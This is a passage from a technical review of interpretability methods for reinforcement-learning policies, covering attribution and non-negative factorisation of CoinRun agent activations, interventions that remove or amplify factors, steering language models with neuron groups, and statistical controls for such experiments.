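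However, attributions to single channels can also be large when their effects cancel out. In the split attribution matrix for the six situations, the first and second units each have a sum of squares of 40, and the fourth has 0.63. The best fit at rank 2 consists almost exactly of one factor for the first unit and one for the second. It nearly leaves out the fourth unit, the only one whose contribution isn't cancelled. Computing net attributions for the activation factors avoids this problem if those factors group the cancelling units together.

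Attribution in the CoinRun agent tended to be concentrated in very few places. In one frame the researchers picked by hand, ten position-channel pairs (each channel here is one of the four factors) accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution. This fits their suspicion that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. However, a hand-picked frame is weak evidence about typical frames, and a total of absolute values includes contributions that cancel each other out.

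In the same frame, the saw factor had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it, although a saw should only lower the value estimate. The researchers' best guess is that when things regularly occur together, the network can divide their effects in odd ways. If a coin and a long wall always mark the end of a level, and the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two solutions give different estimates only when one object appears without the other, which never happens in this example.

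Attribution became harder to read in unusual frames. In one, the agent was crouching against a mottled background, and the network apparently mistook it for a saw. The value estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step. Most factors had large amounts of both positive and negative attribution in that frame, and a significant part of the attribution lay outside all the factors, which the researchers displayed as a separate residual. They suggest that rare frames have little influence on the factorisation because NMF gives every frame equal weight. The factors may therefore be least able to explain the frames that matter most when investigating failures.

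### The value estimate is not the decision

All four factors come from attributions of the value estimate, so they show what raises or lowers the network's estimate of success. The action may depend on other things. An enemy that the agent can no longer avoid lowers the value estimate but need not change the action. A small gap in the floor may determine when the agent jumps but hardly change its chance of finishing the level.

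*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, so two internal states are enough. A value estimate must also reflect how many parts are left, because each correct decision earns a reward.

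They also trained agents on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and compared a shared network with separate networks for the policy and the value function. With separate networks, the policy's representation held 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, and the value function's held 35 per cent more. Information about the agent's last action rose by 23 per cent in the policy's representation and fell by 48 per cent in the value function's. But information about the value itself rose in both, by 37 and 41 per cent respectively. The policy's representation therefore still contains value information, and some factors may well matter for both outputs.

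In a shared network, the value function can also shape layers that the policy uses. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that accurate value estimates need level-specific features that the best policy doesn't need, and that learning them can make the policy generalise worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shared representation may suit value prediction better than the policy if the value function dominates training. Some factors in a shared layer may therefore exist mainly for the value estimate.

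In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level even when the coin had been moved elsewhere. They found that, in place of the coin, the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to rate a location highly. A correct account of the value estimate would therefore give the wrong reason for the agent's movement.

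Integrated gradients works for any output, so an analyst can explain the action directly. The policy's raw outputs, called logits, are only meaningful relative to one another, because adding the same number to all nine leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is therefore better to attribute a difference, such as the logit for jumping minus the logit for moving right:

$$F(a)=z_{\text{jump}}(a)-z_{\text{right}}(a).$$

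A factor that raises both logits equally then gets an attribution of zero. Three of the nine actions in this version of CoinRun do nothing, so a factor that shifts probability from one of them to another has no effect on the game. Adding up their probabilities before computing attributions prevents such a factor from looking important.

### Readable factors and the variety of levels

The CoinRun researchers found no readable features unless they trained the agent on many randomised levels. Under their proposed diversity hypothesis, a network usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as objects or visual patterns, if and only if its training data are varied in that respect. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and simple rules of movement. This would explain why the readable features were objects, and why the layers before and after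 layer 2b were harder to interpret.

To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. They extracted eight factors from each agent's value attributions. Two researchers, who were not shown the number of levels, then judged which factors were readable. To be judged readable, a factor had to respond consistently to the same kind of object, and its effect on the value estimate had to make sense. The table averages the results over agents and judges.

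| Training levels | Readable factors | New levels completed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so the differences in readability do not come from failure to learn the game. The value estimate of one agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind this estimate were irrelevant background objects.

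The researchers acknowledge that the scoring was subjective and noisy, and that a judge could guess something about the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graph. They also acknowledge that they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. They regard the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

Under the scoring rule, a factor that cleanly detects one background object would still lose marks if the value estimate depended on it, because the background should not matter. Agents that memorise levels through the background therefore score badly partly because of how the score is defined. The link between readability and performance on new levels may be weaker under a rule based only on what a factor responds to.

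The training levels also have to vary in the right ways. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on randomly generated levels but always put the coin in the same place. Placing it at random in only 2 per cent of the levels made the agents pursue it much more reliably. Varied layouts can therefore produce a clear coin factor even if nothing in training made the policy depend on coins.

### Other ways to build in the effect

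In 2018, before the CoinRun work, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, factorised a matrix with one row for each hidden unit instead of one for each situation. The columns record how strongly each input affects the unit and how strongly the unit affects each output. To measure the effect of unit $k$ on output $j$, they replaced the unit's activation with its average over the training data and calculated the typical change in the output:

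$$v^{\text{out}}_{kj}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{ij}-\tilde y_{ij}^{(k)}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\tilde y_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the output after the replacement. They measured an input's effect on a unit in the same way, by replacing the input with its average. They then scaled both kinds of effect to between 0 and 1 and applied NMF to get $V\approx TU$. Each row of $U$ is a task, meaning a set of inputs and the outputs they influence, and $T$ shows how much each unit is involved in each task.

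In a test with a known answer, one larger network was trained on the combined data generated by three independent networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 units. The method recovered three tasks, each mainly linking the inputs and outputs of one original network. It also grouped units from different layers, which NMF on the activations of a single layer cannot do. The training penalised connections and removed weak ones, which probably made the three parts easier to separate.

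The results were less clear-cut where the correct answer was unknown. In a network that predicted the prices of three vegetables, one group of units predicted taro and radish prices mainly from earlier taro prices, and the other two groups both contributed to the radish predictions. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge having no rule for choosing the number of tasks. They also point out that their non-negative effects do not show which input values lead to which output values.

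Because the method's scores have no sign, they can't show that two units cancel. In the six situations, replacing either the first or second unit with its average changes the output by about 1.63, compared with 0.21 for the fourth. The method would therefore rate the first two units as by far the most important, although together they have no effect on the output. The method is appealing for a policy because the outputs can be the actions themselves. It suits an agent that receives a few meaningful numbers, such as joint angles or the position of a key, better than one that receives 12,288 pixel values, since the same pixel may show a coin in one frame and a wall in the next.

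Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, look at the network's parameters, the learned weights, instead of its activations. Their method, NPEFF, describes each input $o$ by a Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathcal I(o)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid o)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid o)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid o)^{\top}\Big].$$

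If the parameters change by a small amount $\delta$, the output distribution moves by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}\mathcal I(o)\,\delta$. The unit here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. NPEFF then approximates the matrices of all inputs with shared components:

$$\mathcal I(o_i)\approx\sum_k W_{ik}\,h_kh_k^{\top},\qquad W_{ik}\ge 0 .$$

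Each $h_k$ is a direction in parameter space, and its entries can be positive or negative. Two inputs have large coefficients for the same component if their predictions are sensitive to the same change in the parameters. For a language model, the full matrices would be far too large to store, so Matena and Raffel use compressed versions.

Matena and Raffel have revised the work since 2023 and now test NPEFF on a language model with 360 million parameters. For two of the tasks, human judges found a common theme among the top examples of 78 and 90 per cent of components, compared with 3 and 1 per cent of random groups. They also changed the model's parameters along the direction of a component. Across four tasks, this changed the predictions for the component's top examples on average 12 to 45 times as much as those for random examples. The top examples were not more sensitive to parameter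 changes in general, so the effect was specific to the component.

A comparison with sparse autoencoders illustrates the difference between a factor's activity and its effect on the output. In a task with film reviews, the model made the same prediction on all 16 top examples for 69 per cent of NPEFF components, against 10 per cent of the autoencoder's features. Matena and Raffel attribute this to activations containing a lot of information that is irrelevant to the prediction. A high percentage does not by itself show that a method is good, since simply clustering the gradients reached 100 per cent by assigning each example to a single group.

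Sensitivity to parameters differs from contribution to the output. In the situation (4, 2, 0, 0), the output with weights $u$ is zero. Raising the first weight from 1 to 1.1 changes the output to 0.4, so the situation is sensitive to that weight even though the first group contributes nothing. NPEFF could show which observations a policy handles using the same learned weights, and so which skills further training might damage together. It wouldn't show which action a component favours, and Matena and Raffel caution that finding a component does not prove that the network uses a particular algorithm.

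Computing the matrices should be manageable for a small policy, because nine actions need only nine gradients per observation. A variant that uses only the gradient for the most likely output takes less compute. It matched the full method on a task with two classes, but on one with ten classes it concentrated heavily on the top prediction, so it may miss what contributes to a policy's second most likely action.

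*FACE* stays closer to ordinary NMF. It factorises activations but adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions:

$$\min_{W\ge0,\;H\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|X-WH\|_F^2+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X)\,\|\,p(WH)\big).$$

Here $p(X)$ contains the predicted probabilities from the original activations, and $p(WH)$ contains those from the reconstruction. Multiplicative updates no longer apply because the penalty depends on the layers above, so the program uses projected gradient descent.

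Plain reconstruction can fail on this criterion. A classifier that had correctly recognised every image in a set of trains was only 40 per cent accurate on them after reconstruction with CRAFT, an older NMF method, but remained 100 per cent accurate with *FACE*. On ImageNet, another older method, ICE, had a lower reconstruction error than *FACE* (0.30 against 0.50) but changed the output more (a KL divergence of 0.36 against 0.22). *FACE* minimises this divergence directly, so its lower value is unsurprising. Stronger evidence is that removing its most important factors reduced accuracy more than removing those of either older method.

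The penalty needs tuning. On two of the three image collections, a small $\lambda$ helped, but a very large one made the factors less faithful to the classifier. The third collection had only four classes and tolerated much larger values, so a policy with nine actions might be fairly easy to fit. The experiments used only convolutional image classifiers, factorised each class separately and did not test whether people find the factors easier to understand.

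A factor can preserve the outputs and still include units that together have no net effect on them. With plain NMF at rank 1 on the six situations, the reconstruction of (4, 2, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.19 instead of 0. Adding a strong penalty on output errors changes the factor to (0.86, 0.43, 1, 3), which reproduces all six outputs exactly but raises the reconstruction error from 30 to 36 per cent. The first two units remain in the factor because they often occur with the others, and the penalty does not remove them because their effects on the output cancel.

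None of these three methods was tested on a game-playing policy. The table shows what each could contribute if the outputs are actions or, in the second row, the value estimate.

| What the analyst factorises | What it can say about a policy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, followed by attribution to each factor | how much each factor favours one action over another in a given situation | effects in the residual, and units that cancel within a factor |
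| Attributions of the value estimate | which objects make success look more or less likely | what decides the action |
| Effects on and of each unit | which groups of units link which inputs to which actions, on average | signs, and differences between situations |
| Sensitivity to parameters | which observations rely on the same weights | which action a component favours |
| Activations, with a penalty on changed predictions | which patterns are enough to reproduce the action probabilities | which units within a pattern are responsible |

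## Changing or removing a factor to test it

Attribution estimates what a factor contributes while the network runs as usual. An intervention changes the factor, runs the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original. Intervening gives more direct evidence of cause and effect, but the result depends on what the analyst replaces the factor with and how far the altered activations are from any that occur in normal play.

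### Four ways to change a factor

Let $x$ be the activations in one situation, $h_k$ the factor to test and $w_k$ its coefficient. Zeroing the factor subtracts its contribution and leaves everything else alone, including the reconstruction error:

$$x'=x-w_kh_k .$$

Barez and colleagues measure the effect of such a replacement with a single number $M$ computed from the output, such as the difference between two logits. If the replacement changes the activations from $x$ to $x'$, and $F$ is the rest of the network, the effect is $M(F(x))-M(F(x'))$.

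Zeroing suits a factor that is often absent. If the analyst zeroes the coin factor in a frame with a coin, the later layers receive much the same input as in a frame without one. Zeroing is less suitable for a factor that is always present. If a background factor has a coefficient between 5 and 6 in every recorded frame, setting it to zero creates activations that never occur in play. The output may then change a lot, even if varying the coefficient between 5 and 6 has no effect. Setting the factor's units to zero, rather than subtracting its contribution, is riskier still because it also removes what other factors add to those units.

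Replacing the coefficient with its mean avoids the problem with the background factor:

$$x'=x-(w_k-\bar w_k)h_k .$$

The background coefficient is now 5.5 in every frame, so the test shows whether its variation matters. The mean can be unrealistic too. If the coin factor has a coefficient of 2 at one position in twenty and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.1, which corresponds to a faint coin that never appears in the network's input. The analyst can instead use a coefficient from another recorded situation, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels of their maze agent. Each coefficient is then realistic, although the combination may not be. According to Barez and colleagues, replacement values usually come from a second run with an altered input, while some researchers use zero or the mean.

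Projection removes everything that lies along the factor's direction $v$, whatever its source:

$$x'=xP,\qquad P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Projection doesn't need the coefficients, so the analyst can build it into the network's weights. When factors share no units, projection and zeroing give the same result. For example, projecting (0, 0, 1, 3) out of (2, 1, 1, 3) leaves (2, 1, 0, 0). When factors overlap, projection also removes part of the others. The factors (4, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2, 6) from the earlier example overlap. In a situation that contains only the second, projecting out the first changes the activations from (2, 1, 2, 6) to (−2, −1, 1, 3). The activations change even though the first factor was absent, and two units now have negative values, which a rectifier cannot output.

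Amplifying a factor adds a multiple of it to the activations, $x'=x+\alpha h_k$, and shows whether later layers can respond to it and in which direction. It doesn't show that the policy normally relies on the factor. Suppose the next layer responds only when the coefficient exceeds 3, but the coefficient never exceeds 2 in play. Removing the factor changes nothing, while raising its coefficient to 5 changes the output. Amplifying can also have little effect when the policy does rely on the factor. If the policy already assigns a 99 per cent probability to jumping, amplifying a factor that favours jumping barely changes that probability, although removing the factor might change the action.

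In a convolutional layer, the analyst must also choose which positions to change. Removing the saw factor at one position tests the policy's response to one saw, while removing it everywhere tests whether the policy can avoid saws without that factor.

### Necessary factors and sufficient factors

Removing a factor tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether a set of factors $S$ is sufficient, the analyst keeps those factors and replaces everything else with its average:

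$$x'=\bar x+\sum_{k\in S}(w_k-\bar w_k)h_k .$$

If the agent behaves as before, the set is sufficient in the situations tested. If it doesn't, the missing information may be in the other factors or in the reconstruction error, which this formula also discards.

A factor can pass a test for sufficiency and fail one for necessity, or the reverse. Suppose an agent jumps when either of two factors that represent a saw is active. Each factor is sufficient for the jump but not necessary, so removing one while the other is active doesn't stop the agent from jumping. If the agent jumps only when a saw factor and a factor for standing on the ground are both active, each is necessary but not sufficient.

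So even if removing single factors has no effect, the policy may still use them. Testing groups of factors takes many more runs. With 36 factors in a layer, as in the AlphaZero study, there are 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. Barez and colleagues describe a gradient-based shortcut that estimates the effects of all connections between components from two forward passes and one backward pass. The same idea could help to screen single factors, but its first-order approximation can miss the interactions that make pairs worth testing.

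Training can make both tests easier to pass. Barez and colleagues report on language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In very sparse models, for example with fewer than 1 per cent of weights active, the circuits for particular capabilities became much smaller, and replacing activations with their means confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient. Greater sparsity generally lowered performance, and the training took much more computation. Ordinary policies are trained without this constraint, so they are more likely to have several routes to the same action.

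### Blinding the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun researchers permanently removed two factors, one representing saws and the other enemies moving left, which they had found by applying NMF to attributions of the value estimate. For each factor, they multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by $P$, so that this layer no longer received anything along the factor's direction. (The pooling step between the two layers treats each channel separately, so it makes little difference for a factor that is nearly a single channel.) They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

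| Network and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw factor made saw failures about 34 times as common, and removing the enemy factor made failures from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. Each edit is also a control for the other. Neither edit increased the other kind of failure, though both should have if any damage to layer 2b made the agent clumsy.

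The results also show that these two factors clearly affected the action. Their origin had left this in doubt, because a factor that affects the value estimate need not affect the action. It is less clear how much NMF contributed, because the factors were so close to single channels that each edit was roughly the same as disconnecting one channel from the next layer.

The researchers describe the edits as targeted, with no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities. The figures support this for the saw edit, but after the enemy edit, the number of levels the agent failed because of right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97, far too large a change to be chance. The researchers note that moving enemies can change direction. The agent may have overlooked an enemy that was moving left and hit it after it turned round, in which case the extra failures result from losing the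 ability the researchers meant to remove. The factor may also carry some information about right-moving enemies. Counting only collisions with enemies that had never moved left on screen would help to separate these explanations.

The last row of the table shows that removing the factor only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent hit a saw in 32.20 per cent of levels, an increase of 31.83 percentage points. Removing the factor raised saw failures 34-fold, but that was an increase of only 12.39 points, about 39 per cent of the effect of invisible saws. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50 per cent without harming other abilities. They concluded that the agent had other ways of detecting saws. Without the invisible saws for comparison, the 34-fold increase could easily have been mistaken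 for almost complete blindness.

Two incidents in the unedited agent's play resemble these interventions. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. This agent has no memory, so it can't take account of an object that is missing from the current image. The other incident is the frame in which the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw. That error lowered the value estimate but was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The two cases illustrate the difference between a change in the value estimate and a change in the outcome, but the researchers picked them by hand, so they don't show how common either change is.

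### Steering language models with groups of neurons

The most extensive interventions on factors come from language models. Shafran and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2025, applied semi-NMF to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 factors. They factorised the activations of neurons in the models' MLP layers, which add their output to a running sum. Each neuron $j$ adds a fixed vector $v_j$ in proportion to its activation, so a factor has a direct effect on the sum:

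$$f_k=\sum_j H_{kj}v_j .$$

Adding a multiple of $f_k$ to the running sum is therefore equivalent to amplifying the whole group of neurons.

Before intervening, Shafran and colleagues tested whether the factors responded to recognisable concepts. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a description of each factor from the texts in which it was strongest. For each description, the team generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. They took the highest cosine similarity between the factor and any word's activations in each sentence, and averaged these values to get $\bar a_{\text{concept}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neutral}}$. The detection score is

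$$S=\log\frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

More than 75 per cent of the factors had positive scores, but the scores varied widely between layers. In Llama, with factors initialised from an SVD, the average score was 2.76 in the first layer, 0.94 in layer 12 and 0.47 in the last. If the scores use natural logarithms, factors in the first layer were about 16 times as similar to the concept sentences as to the neutral ones, compared with only 1.6 times in the last layer.

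Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The large public ones, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, used the output of the MLP layers, while the smaller ones were trained on the same data as semi-NMF and had the same number of features. Semi-NMF generally matched or exceeded the public autoencoders on detection and did better than the small ones. The researchers acknowledge that part of its advantage may come from its coefficients, which link each factor directly to the texts that produced it. The detection score therefore depends partly on the quality of the descriptions, and those for the public autoencoders came from a separate automated system.

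To test causal effects, the team gave each model the opening words "I think that" and amplified one of 100 factors while the model continued the text. They adjusted the strength to reach seven set amounts of change in the output distribution, measured by KL divergence. This makes the comparison fairer, since a method can't score higher merely by changing the output more. They tried each factor in both directions and sampled eight continuations per setting, or 112 per factor. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the team kept each factor's best result.

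Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a method that subtracts the average activations for 72 neutral sentences from those for 72 sentences about the concept. The second result is more impressive because difference-in-means uses examples of the desired concept, and Barez and colleagues note that such supervised methods often outperform autoencoders at steering. In early layers, the factors expressed their concepts fairly strongly but made the text less fluent, which lowered the combined scores. A change in an early layer passes through most of the network and can disturb much more than the intended concept.

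Good steering results are somewhat easier to achieve in later layers because each factor's label there came from the words it most promotes or suppresses when multiplied directly into the model's output vocabulary. Amplifying a factor that promotes words about cooking should produce text about cooking, so a good score partly follows from how the label was made. All the methods had this advantage, so their ranking is still informative. Amplifying factors shows that they can push the text towards a concept, but not that the model needs them to write about it.

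Shafran and colleagues found that the factors for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons and that each day also had neurons of its own. In a smaller experiment, they amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that". The core neurons raised the logits of all seven days, by between 4.7 and 6.0. An increase of 5.8 multiplies a word's probability by about 330 relative to that of a word whose logit hasn't changed. Each day's own neurons raised that day's logit, by between 0.5 for Tuesday and 4.5 for Thursday, and usually lowered the others. Only two of the 42 effects on other days were positive: Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's.

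This result is hard to explain as general disturbance because the same treatment had a different and predictable effect for each day. It also shows why it is useful to test parts of a factor separately. Amplifying the full Tuesday factor would have combined a strong effect on every day with a weak effect specific to Tuesday, and the analyst might have called the whole group "Tuesday". A policy could have a similar structure, with some units that respond to several hazards and others that distinguish saws from enemies. Removing a whole saw factor would then damage the response to enemies as well.

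A language model wrote the descriptions and judged the steered text, although its judgements agreed strongly with people's in a check of 50 (a rank correlation of 0.8). The study also used fewer than 500 factors, and a survey by Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, describes semi-NMF as competitive with autoencoders only in small-scale evaluations. It is therefore too early to say that factorisation gives better causal control over language models in general.

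### Rebuilding a policy from its factors

The strictest sufficiency test for a policy replaces the activations $X$ with $WH$ and runs the original upper layers on the result. A looser test trains a new policy that receives only the coefficients. If the new policy plays well, the coefficients contain enough information for good play.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) took the looser approach in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*. They applied NMF to the activations of convolutional policies and used the resulting factors, which they call concepts, as inputs to a set of sparse linear models. In each situation, the distilled policy selects one of these models to predict the action. Each model is a weighted sum with few terms, so a person can see which factors favour that action. They tested the method on Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman, and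 report that the linear models performed well, relied on the same features as the original policy and captured its behaviour in critical states.

Comparing the features matters because a new policy could play well without using the factors in the same way as the original. It can learn from information that the original ignores. For example, a distilled copy of the CoinRun agent could run towards the coin even if the original ignores it, and the two would score equally well on ordinary levels. The rule for choosing between linear models also matters, because a complicated rule could compute much of what the simple models appear to compute.

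In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) used k-means clustering instead of NMF. His method sorts a policy's activations into 64 clusters and trains a new policy whose only input is the number of the current cluster. The original policies, trained with the algorithms PPO and DQN, played Go on a 7-by-7 board against GNU Go, an open-source program. The rebuilt PPO policy won 99.1 per cent of games, compared with 98.5 per cent for the original. The rebuilt DQN policy won 64.1 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent. Pravetz suspects that the original DQN policy did worse because it still made some random exploratory moves during testing, but he did not check this, and he does not claim that clustering improved the policy.

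These win rates are much weaker evidence than they seem. A third policy, trained to imitate GNU Go, put every board in its games into the same cluster. Its rebuilt version therefore received the same input throughout the game, yet it won 98 per cent of the time. A fixed strategy can evidently beat GNU Go on such a small board, so a rebuilt policy can keep its win rate after losing all information about the position. Comparing the rebuilt policy's moves with the original's, board by board, would better test what the clusters preserve.

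PRISM failed on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The PPO policy's reward fell from 15.1 per life to 0.3, no better than random play, and the DQN policy's fell from 9.8 to 0.5. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the cluster number does not indicate. He concludes that the method suits games whose situations fall naturally into separate types.

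Bekkemoen and Langseth's results with NMF on the same game suggest that clustering causes much of the problem. Recording just eight positions for the ball and eight for the paddle would use all 64 clusters, because each combination needs its own. NMF can represent the ball and the paddle with separate factors and combine them freely. The two studies used different policies and training procedures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it illustrates that a sufficiency test can fail because of the form of the summary, even when the activations contain the relevant information.

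Pravetz also tested the rebuilt policies by replacing the cluster number in each of 500 board positions with five alternatives. The chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 cases. He presents this as evidence that the clusters drive the agent's decisions. They must drive the rebuilt policy's decisions, since it has no other input. The experiment shows that different clusters often lead to different moves, but it can't show that the original policy used those clusters.

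Pravetz's removal test is more informative about the rebuilt policy. Whenever a position fell in a chosen cluster, he replaced the policy's move with a random legal one. Doing this for the most common cluster, which covered 33.0 per cent of positions, reduced the win rate from 100 to 90.6 per cent. Doing it for another cluster, which covered only 15.4 per cent, reduced the win rate to 51.8 per cent. As with NMF factors, a cluster's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. But which cluster is important depends on the run. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from three random starts, the agreement between the groupings was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. A second measure, more tolerant of disagreement at the edges of clusters, gave 0.59.

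### Changing the reward instead of the activations

Researchers can also look for the parts of a policy that serve a goal by changing the goal and seeing which weights change. In 2025, a researcher tried this with an agent for Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

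The researcher first looked for goals in the activations. Linear classifiers, called probes, could predict the next item the agent would gather or make, but probes that used only the raw observation did about as well. The observation and the agent's inventory often made the next sensible step obvious. Amplifying the directions found by the probes didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The probes' high accuracy alone would have suggested that the network represented its goals, but the baseline and the intervention contradicted this.

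The second approach was sparse fine-tuning. The researcher trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows or only for making torches, and penalised changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Across 12 rewards, copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fully fine-tuned one. Training on the same reward in different random versions of the game changed many of the same weights, whereas randomly chosen sets of weights would have had almost none in common. Copying the weights for two rewards at once mostly preserved both new behaviours.

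This is good evidence that a small set of changes is enough to redirect the agent, but weaker evidence about where the original agent did its work. The penalty encouraged small changes, and training may have changed the weights that were easiest to adjust, even if they had little to do with the agent's existing goals. The researcher thinks the changes probably strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, such as approaching coal when it is visible. He found no general setting that could direct the agent toward whichever target was chosen.

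Sparse fine-tuning can reveal things that factorising activations would miss, because it searches for weights that can produce a chosen behaviour, whether or not the agent already shows it. NMF only groups units that are active together in the recorded situations. If both methods identified the same units, and removing those units damaged the original behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence that the policy relies on them.

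### Controls for an intervention

Large changes to a layer usually affect behaviour, so the analyst has to compare removing a factor with an unrelated change of the same size. Projecting out a random direction may be too small a change for this comparison. In a layer with 32 units, it removes on average only 1/32, or 3 per cent, of the sum of squares. If the saw factor accounts for 20 per cent, removing it will probably do more damage simply because the change is larger. When the test subtracts a factor's contribution, the analyst can shuffle the entries of $h_k$ among the units and subtract the resulting pattern, which has the same length, as a control. This may give inactive units negative values, however, so it also helps to compare the results with those of removing other factors or single channels that are about as active as the factor under test.

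A test needs more than one random control, because results can vary widely between them. In a different experiment, Pravetz matched the clusters of one Go policy to those of another so that the second could use the first's strategy. His matching procedure won 68.8 per cent of games. Random matchings won 48.4 per cent on average, but individual ones ranged from 0 to 96 per cent, so a comparison with only one of them could have made his procedure look much better or much worse than random matching. He compared five runs of each, and the difference was not statistically significant.

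The analyst should also measure abilities that the factor is not supposed to affect, in enough levels to notice damage. In the CoinRun test, right-moving enemies caused 12 failures in 10,000 levels before any edit. If an edit had doubled that rate, the expected 24 failures would have been only just distinguishable from chance. On 1,000 levels, doubling the rate would have added about one failure, and the edit would have appeared harmless. Levels with many enemies would give a more sensitive test. An agent that hits a saw early in a level also has no chance to hit an enemy later, so a low rate of enemy failures may partly reflect earlier failures at saws.

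Measuring an edit over whole games can also exaggerate its effect. Suppose an edit changes the chosen action in 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another. Over a game of 300 frames, the chance of at least one change is about 95 per cent, and each change can lead the agent into situations it has never met. The analyst should therefore compare action probabilities on the same recorded frames before letting the edited agent play full games. Testing on levels that were not used to find the factor prevents a chance result on the original levels from being counted as confirmation.

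If several interventions agree, it is less likely that the result comes from unrealistic activations. Zeroing, replacing with the mean and using values from other frames all create different departures from normal play. The analyst can also remove the factor gradually, using

$$P_\alpha=I-\alpha\,\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and check whether the effect grows steadily or appears only near complete removal, where the activations are least familiar.

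For each frame, the analyst can measure how the original network's action probabilities change after erasing a saw from the image, and how they change after removing the factor but leaving the saw in place. Similar changes would indicate that the factor carries most of the information about the saw that the policy uses. If erasing the saw has a larger effect, the network has other ways of detecting it. If removing the factor has a larger effect, the factor probably does something besides detecting saws.

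## Judging whether the work is concentrated and whether the factors are modules

An analyst can estimate how many factors carry a behaviour by removing them one at a time and measuring the effect of each removal. To judge whether those factors are modules, the analyst also needs to know how the units connect to one another and whether damage to one group leaves the others working.

### Counting the parts that matter

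Let $e_k$ be the effect of removing part $k$, for example the rise in the agent's failure rate. The participation ratio turns the list of effects into a single number:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k e_k\big)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2}.$$

If $m$ parts have equal effects and the others have none, the ratio is $m$. Effects of 8, 1, 1 and 0 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one part accounts for most of the total effect and two others contribute a little. Doubling every effect leaves the ratio unchanged, so the analyst should also report the total effect. Positive and negative effects would cancel in the numerator, so the formula needs absolute values.

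Taking absolute values counts noise as an effect. If one channel in a layer of 32 has an effect of 10, and measurement noise gives each of the other 31 an apparent effect of 0.5, the ratio is 6 even though only one channel does anything. Testing on more levels reduces the noise, and random controls of the same size show how much remains.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a part. If a factorisation at a higher rank splits the factor with effect 8 into two factors with effects of 4, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.9 with no change in the network. The ratio can also differ between two factorisations that fit equally well if the data do not determine the factors uniquely.

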